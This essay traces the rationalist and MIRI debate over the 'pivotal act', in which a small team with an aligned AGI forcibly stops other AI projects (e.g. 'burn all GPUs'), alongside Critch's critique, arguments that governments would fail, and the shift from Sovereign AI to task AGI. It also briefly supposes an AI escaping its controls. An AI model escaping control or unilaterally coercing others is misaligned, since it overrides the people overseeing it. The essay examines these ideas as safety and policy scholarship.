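# Distrust of governments among AI-risk rationalists and the case for a small team performing a pivotal act

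## What a pivotal act is and who argued about it

From the 2000s to 2022, many of the people who first wrote about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence expected governments to be too slow or too incompetent to stop someone from building a machine that killed everyone. Their main hope was that one careful project would build a powerful but limited AI, keep it under control, and use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. They called that last step a pivotal act. In 2022 Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked among them, argued that planning such an act is itself harmful, and that many companies and states should bring about the same result between them.

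Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Alignment is the work of getting an AGI to pursue what its makers, or humanity, want, even when it is more capable than they are. Both sides of the dispute believe an AGI without careful alignment could cause human extinction.

### The people and the institute

Most of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the people around it. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. Its first aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that aligning such an AI would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research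 to that. Between 2006 and 2012, Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. The forum LessWrong grew out of these posts, and the community around it is known as the rationalists.

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, was MIRI's executive director in 2017 and later became its president, according to MIRI's *Our Team*. Another colleague, Rob Bensinger, joined in 2013 and explains the institute's research and strategy to outsiders, according to his staff profile, MIRI's *Rob Bensinger*. Critch, the best-known critic of the pivotal act, was a research fellow at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and then moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

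This dispute concerns the views that people at MIRI held up to 2022. MIRI has since changed its advice and now calls for a halt to all AI development until someone has solved alignment. In 2025 its staff drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

### A guarded term

Yudkowsky wrote up the idea in 2015 on Arbital, a website where he was assembling background reading on alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* uses the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Most good and bad events no longer matter after a billion years, and the exceptions are those that settle whether humanity gets a long future at all. Preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences would therefore count. Curing cancer would be an enormous good but would not count, because the next AGI project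 would be just as dangerous afterward.

The entry gives more examples of what would and wouldn't count. Raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones would qualify. An expensive treatment that adds five IQ points but works unreliably on people who are already very clever would not, and neither would making a billion dollars on the stock market. The entry lists a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as a borderline case. The definition doesn't require an AI, a small team or the use of force, and a state could in principle perform a pivotal act.

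Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that its users should resist stretching it. He expected this stretching from people whose favourite project had turned out to matter less than they had hoped, and who would then look for some roundabout way in which it was still relevant. Suppose a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant would rather write about self-driving lorries and unemployment, because that paper is sure to get finished. The applicant then argues that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries will find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if each step is true, lorry drivers' jobs are one of a great many influences on world growth, so their effect on an arms race is tiny. Arbital's test is whether the act makes the difference by itself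 or is only a small contribution among many others.

The entry also compares AI research to dealing from a deck of cards. A few cards are aces, which stand for superintelligences, red for good ones and black for fatal ones. The rest are lesser inventions such as voice assistants and chess programs. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. A joker that permanently kept all aces from appearing would be hugely significant, though not necessarily good. A card that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal", and one that slowed the dealing by 1% would hardly matter.

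If the deck holds *r* red aces and *b* black ones, the chance that the first ace drawn is red is *r*/(*r* + *b*). Adding or removing lesser cards, such as voice assistants, changes how long the game lasts but not that chance.

### The change of November 2021

Until late 2021, the word "pivotal" also covered disasters. Under the entry's older wording, an unaligned AI taking over the universe was a pivotal event, just as a successful rescue was. This caused trouble in conversation because people at MIRI liked to ask what the easiest pivotal act would be, and destroying the world looked far easier than saving it.

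LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*, an index of posts on the subject, dates a long dialogue on alignment between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo to 15 November 2021. The next day, with Yudkowsky's agreement, the entry was changed to limit "pivotal act" to good events that decisively settle a win or make one far more likely. Bad events, which the term had also covered, were renamed "existential catastrophes", and the two categories together became "astronomically significant events". Anyone reading older MIRI material has to check which sense of "pivotal act" is meant.

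The new wording describes a shift among "AI alignment researchers" in general, which probably overstates how many people used the term. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong post under a pen name, Raemon (2022) recalled hearing the term discussed only from 2020, five years after the entry appeared, and seeing it spread quickly once MIRI published its 2021 conversations. Raemon thought most people had picked it up from context and never read the definition. One reader replied that the "researchers" were almost certainly about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office.

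### The acute risk period

A pivotal act was meant to end the acute risk period, the time during which someone could build an AGI that destroys humanity and nothing reliable prevents it. MIRI (2017) set out the reasoning in the strategy section of a fundraising appeal, working backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that people first need a stable period in which to work out what a good future is and learn how to bring it about, and that this period cannot begin until the acute risk period ends. MIRI wanted to leave the large questions until then because it expected catastrophic results if anyone made irreversible decisions about the far future under heavy time pressure.

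MIRI's writers did not expect the danger from AGI to pass by itself. They thought more and more people would become able to build one as the knowledge spread and computers got cheaper. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky estimated that five more actors would be able to do so within two years of the first. He argued that if the leading companies all held back, they would only delay the problem unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. In a comment under Soares's *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), Bensinger wrote that a mass-market personal computer would eventually be enough to train an AGI that destroys the world.

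This is why people disagreed about whether mere delay counts. Raemon complained that people were using "pivotal act" for anything that held AGI back by a few years or decades. A commenter answered that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for using the time. Six years would be enough, on this view, if a second plan were sure to succeed as long as humanity survived that long. Another commenter's standard example was a ten-year delay spent on solving alignment. Bensinger was stricter in the thread under Soares's post, where he wrote that a pivotal act fails if it "merely delays doom" and does not pause the spread of AGI indefinitely.

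### What the two sides meant in 2022

By 2022 the term had acquired a looser everyday sense, which Critch criticized first. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, published that April, Critch (2022) described people in and around the rationalist community who thought the best or only way to reduce the risk was for a team with safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, even if without violence. Critch wrote that some of them were joking, often about melting every chip factory, but at least a dozen were not. This sense specifies an actor and a means that the Arbital definition leaves open: an AGI development team, coercing everyone else in the field.

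In *AGI Ruin*, published that June, Yudkowsky used the term for a large task that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". He specified the result but left the method open. In practice the difference between the two senses was smaller than the wording suggests, because his usual example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. He offered it as a rough measure of how much power the task would take and denied advocating it, but a reader could understandably take it as a plan to attack other people's property.

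Critch widened his criticism later in June 2022 with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which defines a pivotal act as a single world-changing act, by one person, institution or AI system, that is enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. He did not object to moving humanity onto a safer path. He called the safer state of the world a pivotal outcome, and used the term pivotal process for reaching it through separate steps by many institutions, including states.

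Which objections apply depends on how "pivotal act" is defined. A project that made people much more intelligent, with their consent, could be a pivotal act under Arbital's definition without coercing anyone. Critch's April objections would not apply to it because they concern force, but his June objection, that one institution should not try to change the world's course alone, might still apply.

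Some objected to the term itself. In the comments on Raemon's post, one critic argued that it draws an artificial line through the space of possible actions and tempts people to look for heroic ones. The critic pointed out that engineers make a nuclear power station safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence so that failures do not spread, rather than by making one strong intervention. The critic also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. A defender of the term replied that AGI is new in history, and that people who rely on a rule of thumb about complex systems get no warning when they reach an exception: "You just die if you over-rely on the heuristic."

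The defender is right that rules of thumb cannot settle a particular case, but the novelty of AGI is not evidence that this case requires one decisive act. That conclusion depends on a further belief, that AGI will bring a sudden break with no gradual route to safety, which the critic doubted. Raemon argued more modestly that people who dislike the idea should drop the term rather than water it down, but that any plan, or set of plans, still has to show how the acute risk period ends. Raemon thought many plans that sounded helpful would not end it, even in combination.

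Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger held that the acute risk period would end well only if somebody did something drastic and effective, most likely with an aligned AGI, and that a government was unlikely to be the one to do it. Critch accepted more of this than their sharp exchange suggests. He agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that if other projects are allowed to continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build the fatal one. He also wanted humanity to have the means to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he opposed an AGI company planning to do this itself.

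They disagree on two points. The first is whether governments act on warnings. Critch thought AI companies could win support for regulation by showing outsiders surprising new capabilities, well before anyone needed to use force. A commenter under his April post called this the biggest crux, arguing that calling the task the United Nations' job does no good without some way to make the United Nations care. The second point is whether a small team could be capable enough to build such an AI and trustworthy enough to use it on everyone else's behalf.

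## Why they expected governments to fail

Yudkowsky doubted that governments could handle AGI long before he wrote about pivotal acts. In May 2003, on a mailing list, he challenged Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin scientist who wanted governments to regulate AI. He asked Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds if a government tried to enforce it. He wrote that nobody who favoured regulation had ever managed this. Hibbard (2003) answered in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that the case for regulation rested on how likely unsafe AI was without it, and that he did not claim to know how to regulate.

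Both of them could be right, since a problem can need a government and still be too hard for any government to solve. Over the next fourteen years, Yudkowsky and people around him gave several independent reasons for thinking AGI was too hard for governments. They expected governments to notice late, to race one another, to leave decisions with people who gain nothing by getting them right, and to misjudge disasters that have never happened.

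### Everyone, a majority or a few

Their reasoning built on Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter for an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. The chapter sorts ways of reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs the cooperation of most members of a large body, such as a parliament, an electorate or the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to finish a particular task.

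Yudkowsky wrote that unanimous strategies are unworkable, though people still propose them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work if their supporters are lucky and have decades to build a movement. He warned that history books mostly cover the movements that had some effect and omit the far larger number that had none. He thought local strategies were usually the most promising, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing politics worldwide.

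Yudkowsky thought the right strategy for AI depended on the technology. A majoritarian strategy, which needs most AI projects to cooperate but not all, could work if the first powerful AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself and if many friendly AIs could protect people from a few hostile ones. Governments could then require researchers to report how they keep their systems friendly, or penalise those whose AIs cause damage, and such laws might prevent enough mistakes, though not all. But if the first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity, a majoritarian strategy fails if even one project is careless. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely and planned for that case. He added that people could switch to a majoritarian strategy if the jumps never came.

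This argument applies even to competent and honest governments, because a legislature that needs ten years to pass a law is no help against an AI system that becomes dangerous in ten weeks. If AI improves slowly, the argument is much weaker, and Yudkowsky himself says laws would then be worth having.

Yudkowsky also worried about enforcement. He could imagine institutions controlling the few, extremely expensive supercomputers of the time, but he expected ordinary laptops to match them before long. Inspectors trying to stop nuclear proliferation can watch plutonium and enriched uranium, but the raw material of AI was already in people's phones and dishwashers. He would not have supported restrictions on supercomputers for AI research, because the benefit was uncertain and the whole field would fight them, but he said he would not put much effort into opposing them either.

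### Noticing too late

In his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued against the common view that governments can wait until the danger is visible. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when two actors in the room pretended not to care.

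According to Yudkowsky, each student looks to the others for a cue while trying to seem calm, so they all signal to each other that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm solves this problem. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that AGI will never have an equivalent, because people will be able to dispute every sign of it.

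Some of his evidence came from inventors. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw one three years later. Most people knew far less than Wright or Fermi. The date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, but everyone else tends to guess it from how hard the problem looks to them.

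A reader of the essay illustrated the point with a 20-sided die that is rolled until a 1 comes up. Each roll has a 1 in 20 chance of ending the wait, so the expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls just before the 1 appears. If the last breakthrough arrives this way, an honest forecaster will give the same estimate every year and can never warn that it is close.

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. One said a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking any, and the other said a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense in reading pronouns. A few months later, researchers made an unexpected advance on the test,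 though they did not reach 80%. He concluded that the panel's confidence about the coming decades did not come from any model of progress.

He used a survey of 352 AI researchers in a similar way. Researchers asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others, asked when all occupations could be automated, gave a 50% chance within 121 years. A commenter thought this was less damning than it looked, because the second group had first estimated dates for several particular jobs and may have felt obliged to place "all occupations" well after the latest of those dates.

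The essay is mainly about why researchers put off work on alignment, and it applies to governments indirectly, because officials learn about AI from researchers. It makes a good case that no sign will convince everybody, but it does not establish that governments need such a sign, since they can act while experts still disagree. Another commenter pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drilled them to, so a rehearsed response might work even on an ambiguous signal. Yudkowsky concluded that people who wait will in the average case do nothing until it is essentially over, and MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) relayed this conclusion.

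### Racing

The economist James Miller argued in *Singularity Rising* (2012) that even a government that sees the danger of AI may go ahead with developing it for fear of a rival. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, quoted the argument the following year in *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions on how leaders would cope with AI.

Miller imagined the American and Chinese militaries both trying to build a superhuman AI, each able to go slowly or quickly. Going slowly makes the AI less likely to destroy humanity. If China goes slowly, the United States may be tempted to hurry, accepting some extra danger for a much better chance of winning. If China hurries, the United States may hurry too, to avoid losing. China reasons the same way, so both hurry, although both would have preferred an agreement to go slowly. Game theorists call this a Prisoners' Dilemma.

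Whether it really is one depends on how the leaders rate extinction against defeat. Suppose that a fast country beats a slow one nine times in ten, that equal speeds mean equal odds, and that an AI built in a hurry has a 10% chance of killing everyone while a slow one has none. Count winning as 1, losing as 0 and extinction as −*L*. The payoffs to one country are then:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes quickly |
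|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.09*L* |
| Go quickly | 0.81 − 0.09*L* | 0.45 − 0.1*L* |

If *L* is below about 3.4, hurrying is better whatever the rival does, as Miller feared. Between 3.4 and 35, each country does best by copying the other. Two governments in that range have no reason to cheat if they can check on each other, so they need inspection and trust. The figures are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on what leaders believe. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% instead of 10%, hurrying against a slow rival is better until *L* reaches about 440.

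Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, gave an informal version of the hopeful reply in *Elites and AI*. She argued that somebody would have benefited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first, but nobody benefits from an AI that kills everyone, so there is a strong incentive to work on the problem together. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely", without explaining why. One assumption was that the first country with an obedient superhuman AI could immediately shut down its rivals' projects. A pivotal act relies on much the same power, so anyone who rejects that assumption has a reason to doubt both the race and the pivotal act.

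Miller did not expect private companies to behave any better than governments. He compared investors in a dangerous AI company to gamblers betting on a racehorse with poor odds, in a race where the world ends if the horse loses. A gambler should bet everything on that horse, because if it loses, the money will no longer matter.

### Nobody gains by getting it right

*Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky's book on when an outsider can reasonably claim to know better than the experts, says little about AI. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, contrasts the stock market with a central bank. Anyone who spots a mistake in the price of a big company's shares can make a fortune by trading on it, and the trade corrects the price. Yudkowsky therefore did not expect to beat the market, but he thought he could tell from economists' blogs that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money,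 and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth.

Outsiders could not correct that mistake, because only the bank controls Japan's money supply. Its governors could correct it but would earn no bonus if the economy grew. A mistake can last for years under those conditions even if many economists see it and nobody involved is stupid. By the same argument, officials who could prevent an AI catastrophe may get no reward for doing so.

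In 2013 the Bank of Japan changed course under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and a new prime minister, Shinzo Abe. It set out to double the money supply, and Yudkowsky reported real growth of 2.3% immediately afterwards. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* later disputed the example, arguing that Yudkowsky's mistake undermines a key point of the book. Inflation had not risen much, and the discussion centred on whether the bank had done enough to test his advice. A short period of good growth is weak evidence about monetary policy.

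The story also supports a less bleak conclusion than the one Yudkowsky drew. As he acknowledged, Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank of Japan, and earlier governments had pressed it to print more money. Abe then campaigned on the issue, won and got the policy changed. The political system corrected the mistake, but too slowly to reassure anyone who expects no second chance with AGI.

In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called Yudkowsky's insights into how bureaucracies fail "gold". Yudkowsky warned against overusing them, writing in *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter of the book, that a sloppy analyst will find inadequacy every time they look, "whether or not it's there".

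An important difference between the Japanese example and AGI is that a central banker can live comfortably through a recession, whereas an AGI that kills everyone also kills the officials who failed to stop it. Officials who believe in the danger therefore have a very strong incentive to act, but those who do not are no better motivated than the bank's governors were.

### The argument for hope

In 2013 Muehlhauser asked LessWrong's readers whether the world's elites would navigate the creation of AI "just fine", without the special efforts that people like Yudkowsky thought necessary. His own answer in *Elites and AI* was "probably not". He first set out the best case he could for the other side, crediting its basic structure to Carl Shulman, an AI-risk researcher, but noting that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details.

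The argument that elites would handle AI well had three steps. First, elites are likely to take safety measures if they can see AI coming. They had dealt effectively with the risk from asteroids and were spending heavily on climate change, and an AI catastrophe would hurt them personally in a way that climate change might not. Second, they probably will see it coming, because new ideas usually take years of tinkering to pay off and performance in vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly. Third, if they take safety measures, these will work, because leaders can find the best experts by simple signs such as Nobel prizes, early AIs can help make later ones safe, and arms races can be overcome.

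Muehlhauser remained worried for three reasons. Elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%. He also thought whatever elites did would probably be insufficient.

He called the argument rough, and it depends on three steps. If each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before, the chance that all three hold is only about half. Muehlhauser doubted every step but did not refute any one of them. His doubt about the measures themselves is the hardest to answer with history, because it concerns the difficulty of alignment more than the quality of governments. The cryptographer Wei Dai made a similar point in *Elites and AI*. He could imagine years of apparent progress in controlling AI, followed by a last-minute scramble by elites once some system became clever enough to escape its controls.

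Others in the same circle were more hopeful. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought elites would handle AI about as well as human limitations allowed. He was impressed that countries had used only two nuclear weapons although more than 10,000 existed, and that assassins killed so few political leaders. He thought even people who cared nothing for the distant future would want to prevent an AI catastrophe, because it would threaten people alive today. He believed that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, and that information about AI's dangers was spreading.

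Readers disputed Sinick's remaining example, the Manhattan Project. He thought its scientists had done little checking before they dismissed the fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and he expected people to check such risks more carefully in future. Readers replied that the physicists had done the calculations before the first test and had found the danger negligible.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, based his optimism on how he expected the technology to develop. In the scenario quoted in *Elites and AI*, it becomes fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AI able to compete with people at most work is coming. Researchers move to more relevant problems, and governments start to worry about safety. People get practice at controlling AI because each new problem is only slightly harder than the last, and the consequences of failure only slightly worse. Companies also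 have a commercial reason to keep their systems under control, because an AI that ignores instructions is of little use to them. Christiano also listed ways this could go wrong.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more about how suddenly AI would improve than about politicians. Christiano expected gradual improvement, which would give governments repeated warnings and several chances to respond, while Yudkowsky expected a jump that might leave them with neither.

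### What MIRI found in the historical record

The belief that elites fail to act on warnings rested mainly on historical failures, but there was also a psychological reason to expect elites to misjudge AGI in particular. Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft of his chapter, noted that actuarial tables exist for asteroid strikes but not for AI catastrophes, and that many biases get worse when people are short of time or information.

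MIRI asked Sinick to look at how policy-makers had handled comparable events, and promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, published in 2013, reports the first results. Sinick and MIRI began by listing six features that would make a past case a good guide to AGI:

1. The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world has very little experience of it.
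3. A good outcome may need difficult coordination between countries.
4. Preparing properly may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a disaster for the whole world, and success would benefit all of it.

Climate change was a poor match for AGI on this list. Its harms will fall mostly on poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have much less at stake themselves. MIRI estimated that a middling case would cost the poorest people about 20% of GDP a year. It found few qualified scientists who thought even severe warming by 2100 would do more than begin to make some regions uninhabitable. MIRI concluded that the response to climate change is probably weak evidence of how governments would handle AGI.

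Geomagnetic storms, the bursts of solar activity that can damage satellites and power grids, were too small a threat. Estimates of the expected loss ranged from $30 million to $30 billion a year. Even the highest estimate adds up to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone roughly $13 trillion.

The eradication of smallpox, completed in 1979, was a success of global cooperation, but it is only a partial analogy for AGI. Smallpox had been around for millennia, and several countries had already eliminated it. Those countries also stood to save money if it was eradicated everywhere, since the United States was spending about $100 million a year on routine vaccination in 1968.

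The financial crisis of 2008 was the most informative case. Sinick relied on one book, *After the Music Stopped* by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Blinder blamed bubbles in housing and bonds, too much borrowing, lax regulation, disgraceful mortgage lending, unregulated securities that banks built on those mortgages, failures by rating agencies, and pay that encouraged people to gamble. The crisis was still only partly like AGI, because financial crises had happened before, preventing this one required national coordination more than global, and it was not a matter of life and death for most of those involved.

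Sinick still thought the crisis was relevant because it did a lot of damage, because it hurt many people in power who nevertheless failed to see the problem and prevent it, and because the reasons for their failure might apply to AI. Senior officials had ignored Brooksley Born, a US regulator who warned about excessive borrowing, and some risks went unattended because no agency was responsible for them. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal with AI successfully. MIRI summarised it as a small reason for concern.

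Sinick looked at three more cases only in passing. Experts disagreed so much about cyberwarfare that he would have needed dozens of hours to form a view. He thought leaders had made many poor decisions before and during the Cuban missile crisis, and that even a 1% chance of all-out nuclear war would make their conduct evidence against trusting elites with AI. MIRI labelled this a guess. The third case, chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, may be evidence for trusting elites. After summarising the first hundred pages of a book on the subject, Sinick thought policy-makers might have solved a global problem surprisingly quickly, though people still argue about whether they acted soon enough.

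MIRI said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Years before COVID-19, it listed pandemics among the cases for later study, along with nuclear proliferation and the Iraq War.

### From past failures to AGI

The historical evidence that governments would fail was weaker than people's confidence suggested. When Muehlhauser first explained why he was worried, he cited the financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War as examples of elite failure. MIRI's own study later found that climate change was a poor comparison and the financial crisis a weak one, and it did not cover Iraq. It also set aside smallpox, the clearest success, on similar grounds. That left one small piece of evidence against policy-makers, a guess about Cuba and a possible success on ozone.

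The choice of cases also affects how competent governments seem. People remember disasters better than averted ones, and those who already distrust governments will think of failures first. The nuclear record looks better if one judges the outcome rather than the risks leaders took. Sinick cited it for hope, because nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and he cited the Cuban crisis for alarm, because leaders had run a serious risk of using many. Both observations are correct. A 1% risk usually turns out well, but it is far too high if it could end civilisation.

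Governments also handle some problems better than others. A commenter on *Elites and AI* suggested asking which problems governments handle intelligently and how AI might become one of them. The commenter's examples were weather forecasting, disease research and a statistical model that helped New York's fire inspectors decide which buildings to visit. The commenter proposed assigning AI to a dull technical department staffed by people with doctorates, for whom working there would be one of the best jobs in their field. They expected this to work better if no sudden shock, like the Soviet launch of Sputnik, turned AI into a national contest.

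A poor record for governments also doesn't show how a small private team would do. A team would also have to notice the danger in time and resist the temptation to race, with far less experience of handling emergencies. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for local strategies does compare the two, but only on how many people have to cooperate. That argument is the part of the case that depends least on history. No past event involved a technology that could kill everyone after a single mistake, so neither the ozone case nor the financial crisis can confirm or refute the argument.

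### Was it just libertarianism?

A simpler explanation is that the rationalists leaned libertarian and would have distrusted governments on any subject. Yudkowsky's challenge to Hibbard fits this explanation. So does *Inadequate Equilibria*, which explains bad policy by what officials stand to gain, as free-market economists often do.

Their particular complaints fit a general opposition to regulation less well. Yudkowsky's main example of government failure was a central bank that did too little, and by his account an elected prime minister corrected the problem. The case that most worried MIRI was a financial crisis that Blinder blamed partly on lax regulation. Miller expected private companies to gamble with the world just as rival armies would. A committed opponent of regulation would probably not have conceded, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, that laws might be enough if AI developed slowly,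 or have been untroubled by limits on supercomputers.

Politics may still have affected how readily people accepted the arguments, and Yudkowsky was quicker to ask for an enforceable rule than to try to write one. But a general dislike of the state does not explain why, in 2025, MIRI's staff were drafting an international agreement to restrict AI.

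## The plan for one careful project to end the danger

Yudkowsky's case for local strategies left open who would carry one out. In the early years he meant his own institute to do it.

### From a founding aim to a last resort

The Singularity Institute gave its purpose on its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean what people later called aligned. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* reported his announcement when the institute became a tax-exempt charity in April 2001. He said its long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the "seed AI" that would become the first AI beyond human level. A seed AI can understand and rewrite itself, so each improvement helps it make the next.

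The year before, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) had assumed that such an AI would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. He marked large parts of that document obsolete within months, but he and his colleagues still intended to build the AI. In 2001 they started work on Flare, a programming language to help them do so, and cancelled it in 2003.

The official wording became less direct over the next decade. From 2007 the institute's purpose was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and to foster a community of researchers. From 2010 it was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and more generally to improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology. In 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky rewrote the mission again, listing research, raising awareness and giving advice before a fourth task: "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence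 with humane, stable goals".

The words "as necessary" were a compromise, as Muehlhauser explained in a footnote to MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). Yudkowsky usually talked as if MIRI, or an equivalent group, would create the AI. Muehlhauser hoped this would never be necessary, and noted that few people gave a nonprofit research group much chance of building it first. He kept the option because he feared elites would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, when it would be very hard to finish the mathematics in time.

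That October, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three outsiders who had doubts about MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was "just go do it". He added that the work did not have to happen in MIRI's basement, but whoever did it would have to care far more about safety than any AI project then did, and from the first day. He had never had much hope of approaching some AGI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and giving it results that would make its AI safe.

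If he was right about that, giving every AI developer good advice would not be enough, and somebody would have to run their own careful project. His visitors were not convinced. Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people do, the later in a system's development they can apply it. Amodei asked whether a careful team could use a vision system as a component if Google had built it without considering safety.

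Yudkowsky was mostly happy with that, because a vision system only supplies beliefs about the world. He worried more about the parts of an AI that choose actions, especially actions that change its own code, because one error there could permanently corrupt its purpose. He argued that a team can be less strict about many of the components if it starts with a safe overall design, but that it probably can't add such a design after building the components. He also doubted that testing would help much. Ten thousand good results in simulation are weak evidence about the first real trial if the system has become superintelligent in between, because the trial no longer comes from the same distribution. Nobody at the meeting settled whether Steinhardt's sliding scale was right, and the case for a separate project depends heavily on that question.

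### From running the world to doing one job

In the early plans, the AI would have made its own decisions about the future. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a goal for it called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then do that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement a Sovereign, and one that carries out orders a genie. Writers at MIRI came to prefer a kind of genie called a task AGI.

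Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains why a task AGI might be easier to make safe. Its orders are limited in scope, so it can finish them with limited effort. An AI told to paint one car pink should paint the car and stop, rather than keep trying to improve its score. A task AGI can also ask its operators questions before and during the work. Its makers can try to limit its abilities to what the job requires, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. They also have less to specify, because describing how to cure cancer without killing the patients is difficult but may be simpler than describing everything that people value. The entry estimates that all this might only take the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

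The main disadvantage of a task AGI is moral hazard, because its operators can give it a selfish order whenever it is running. The builders of a Sovereign are tempted mainly during development, before they have any special power.

In the comments on the Arbital entry, Christiano argued that the restriction would add little safety and that an AI that had to consult people on every medium- or long-term decision would soon be at a hopeless disadvantage. He suggested an AI that would usually predict a person's instructions and act on the prediction, asking only occasionally. He expected most wrong predictions to be harmless, because an AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to know that its user would not order their own death. A defender of task AGI replied that Christiano had not yet shown that bad predictions were the only way his design could kill people. The defender thought it more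 than 50% likely that a Sovereign would be much harder to build than a cautious genie, but allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, in which case a Sovereign would be only about 1% harder.

Christiano's worry about speed is awkward for a plan in which the careful project must stay ahead of careless ones. The entry's case for task AGI is also entirely technical, and MIRI never publicly explained when or why its strategy changed. The 2013 mission still described an AI with humane goals, which fits a Sovereign better than a task AGI. By April 2017, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) listed task AGI among the subjects staff intended to write about, and by December task AGI was part of the published strategy.

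### The eight steps

In its December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI worked backwards from a good future, asking at each step what would most likely have brought it about, until it reached something people could work on at once. The chain had eight steps:

1. A good long-run future for all sentient beings. People need time to find out what it would look like.
2. A stable period. People could also use it to improve their judgement and to solve alignment for AIs that act on their own.
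3. An end to the acute risk period, without which nothing is stable. MIRI expected this to take a new technology.
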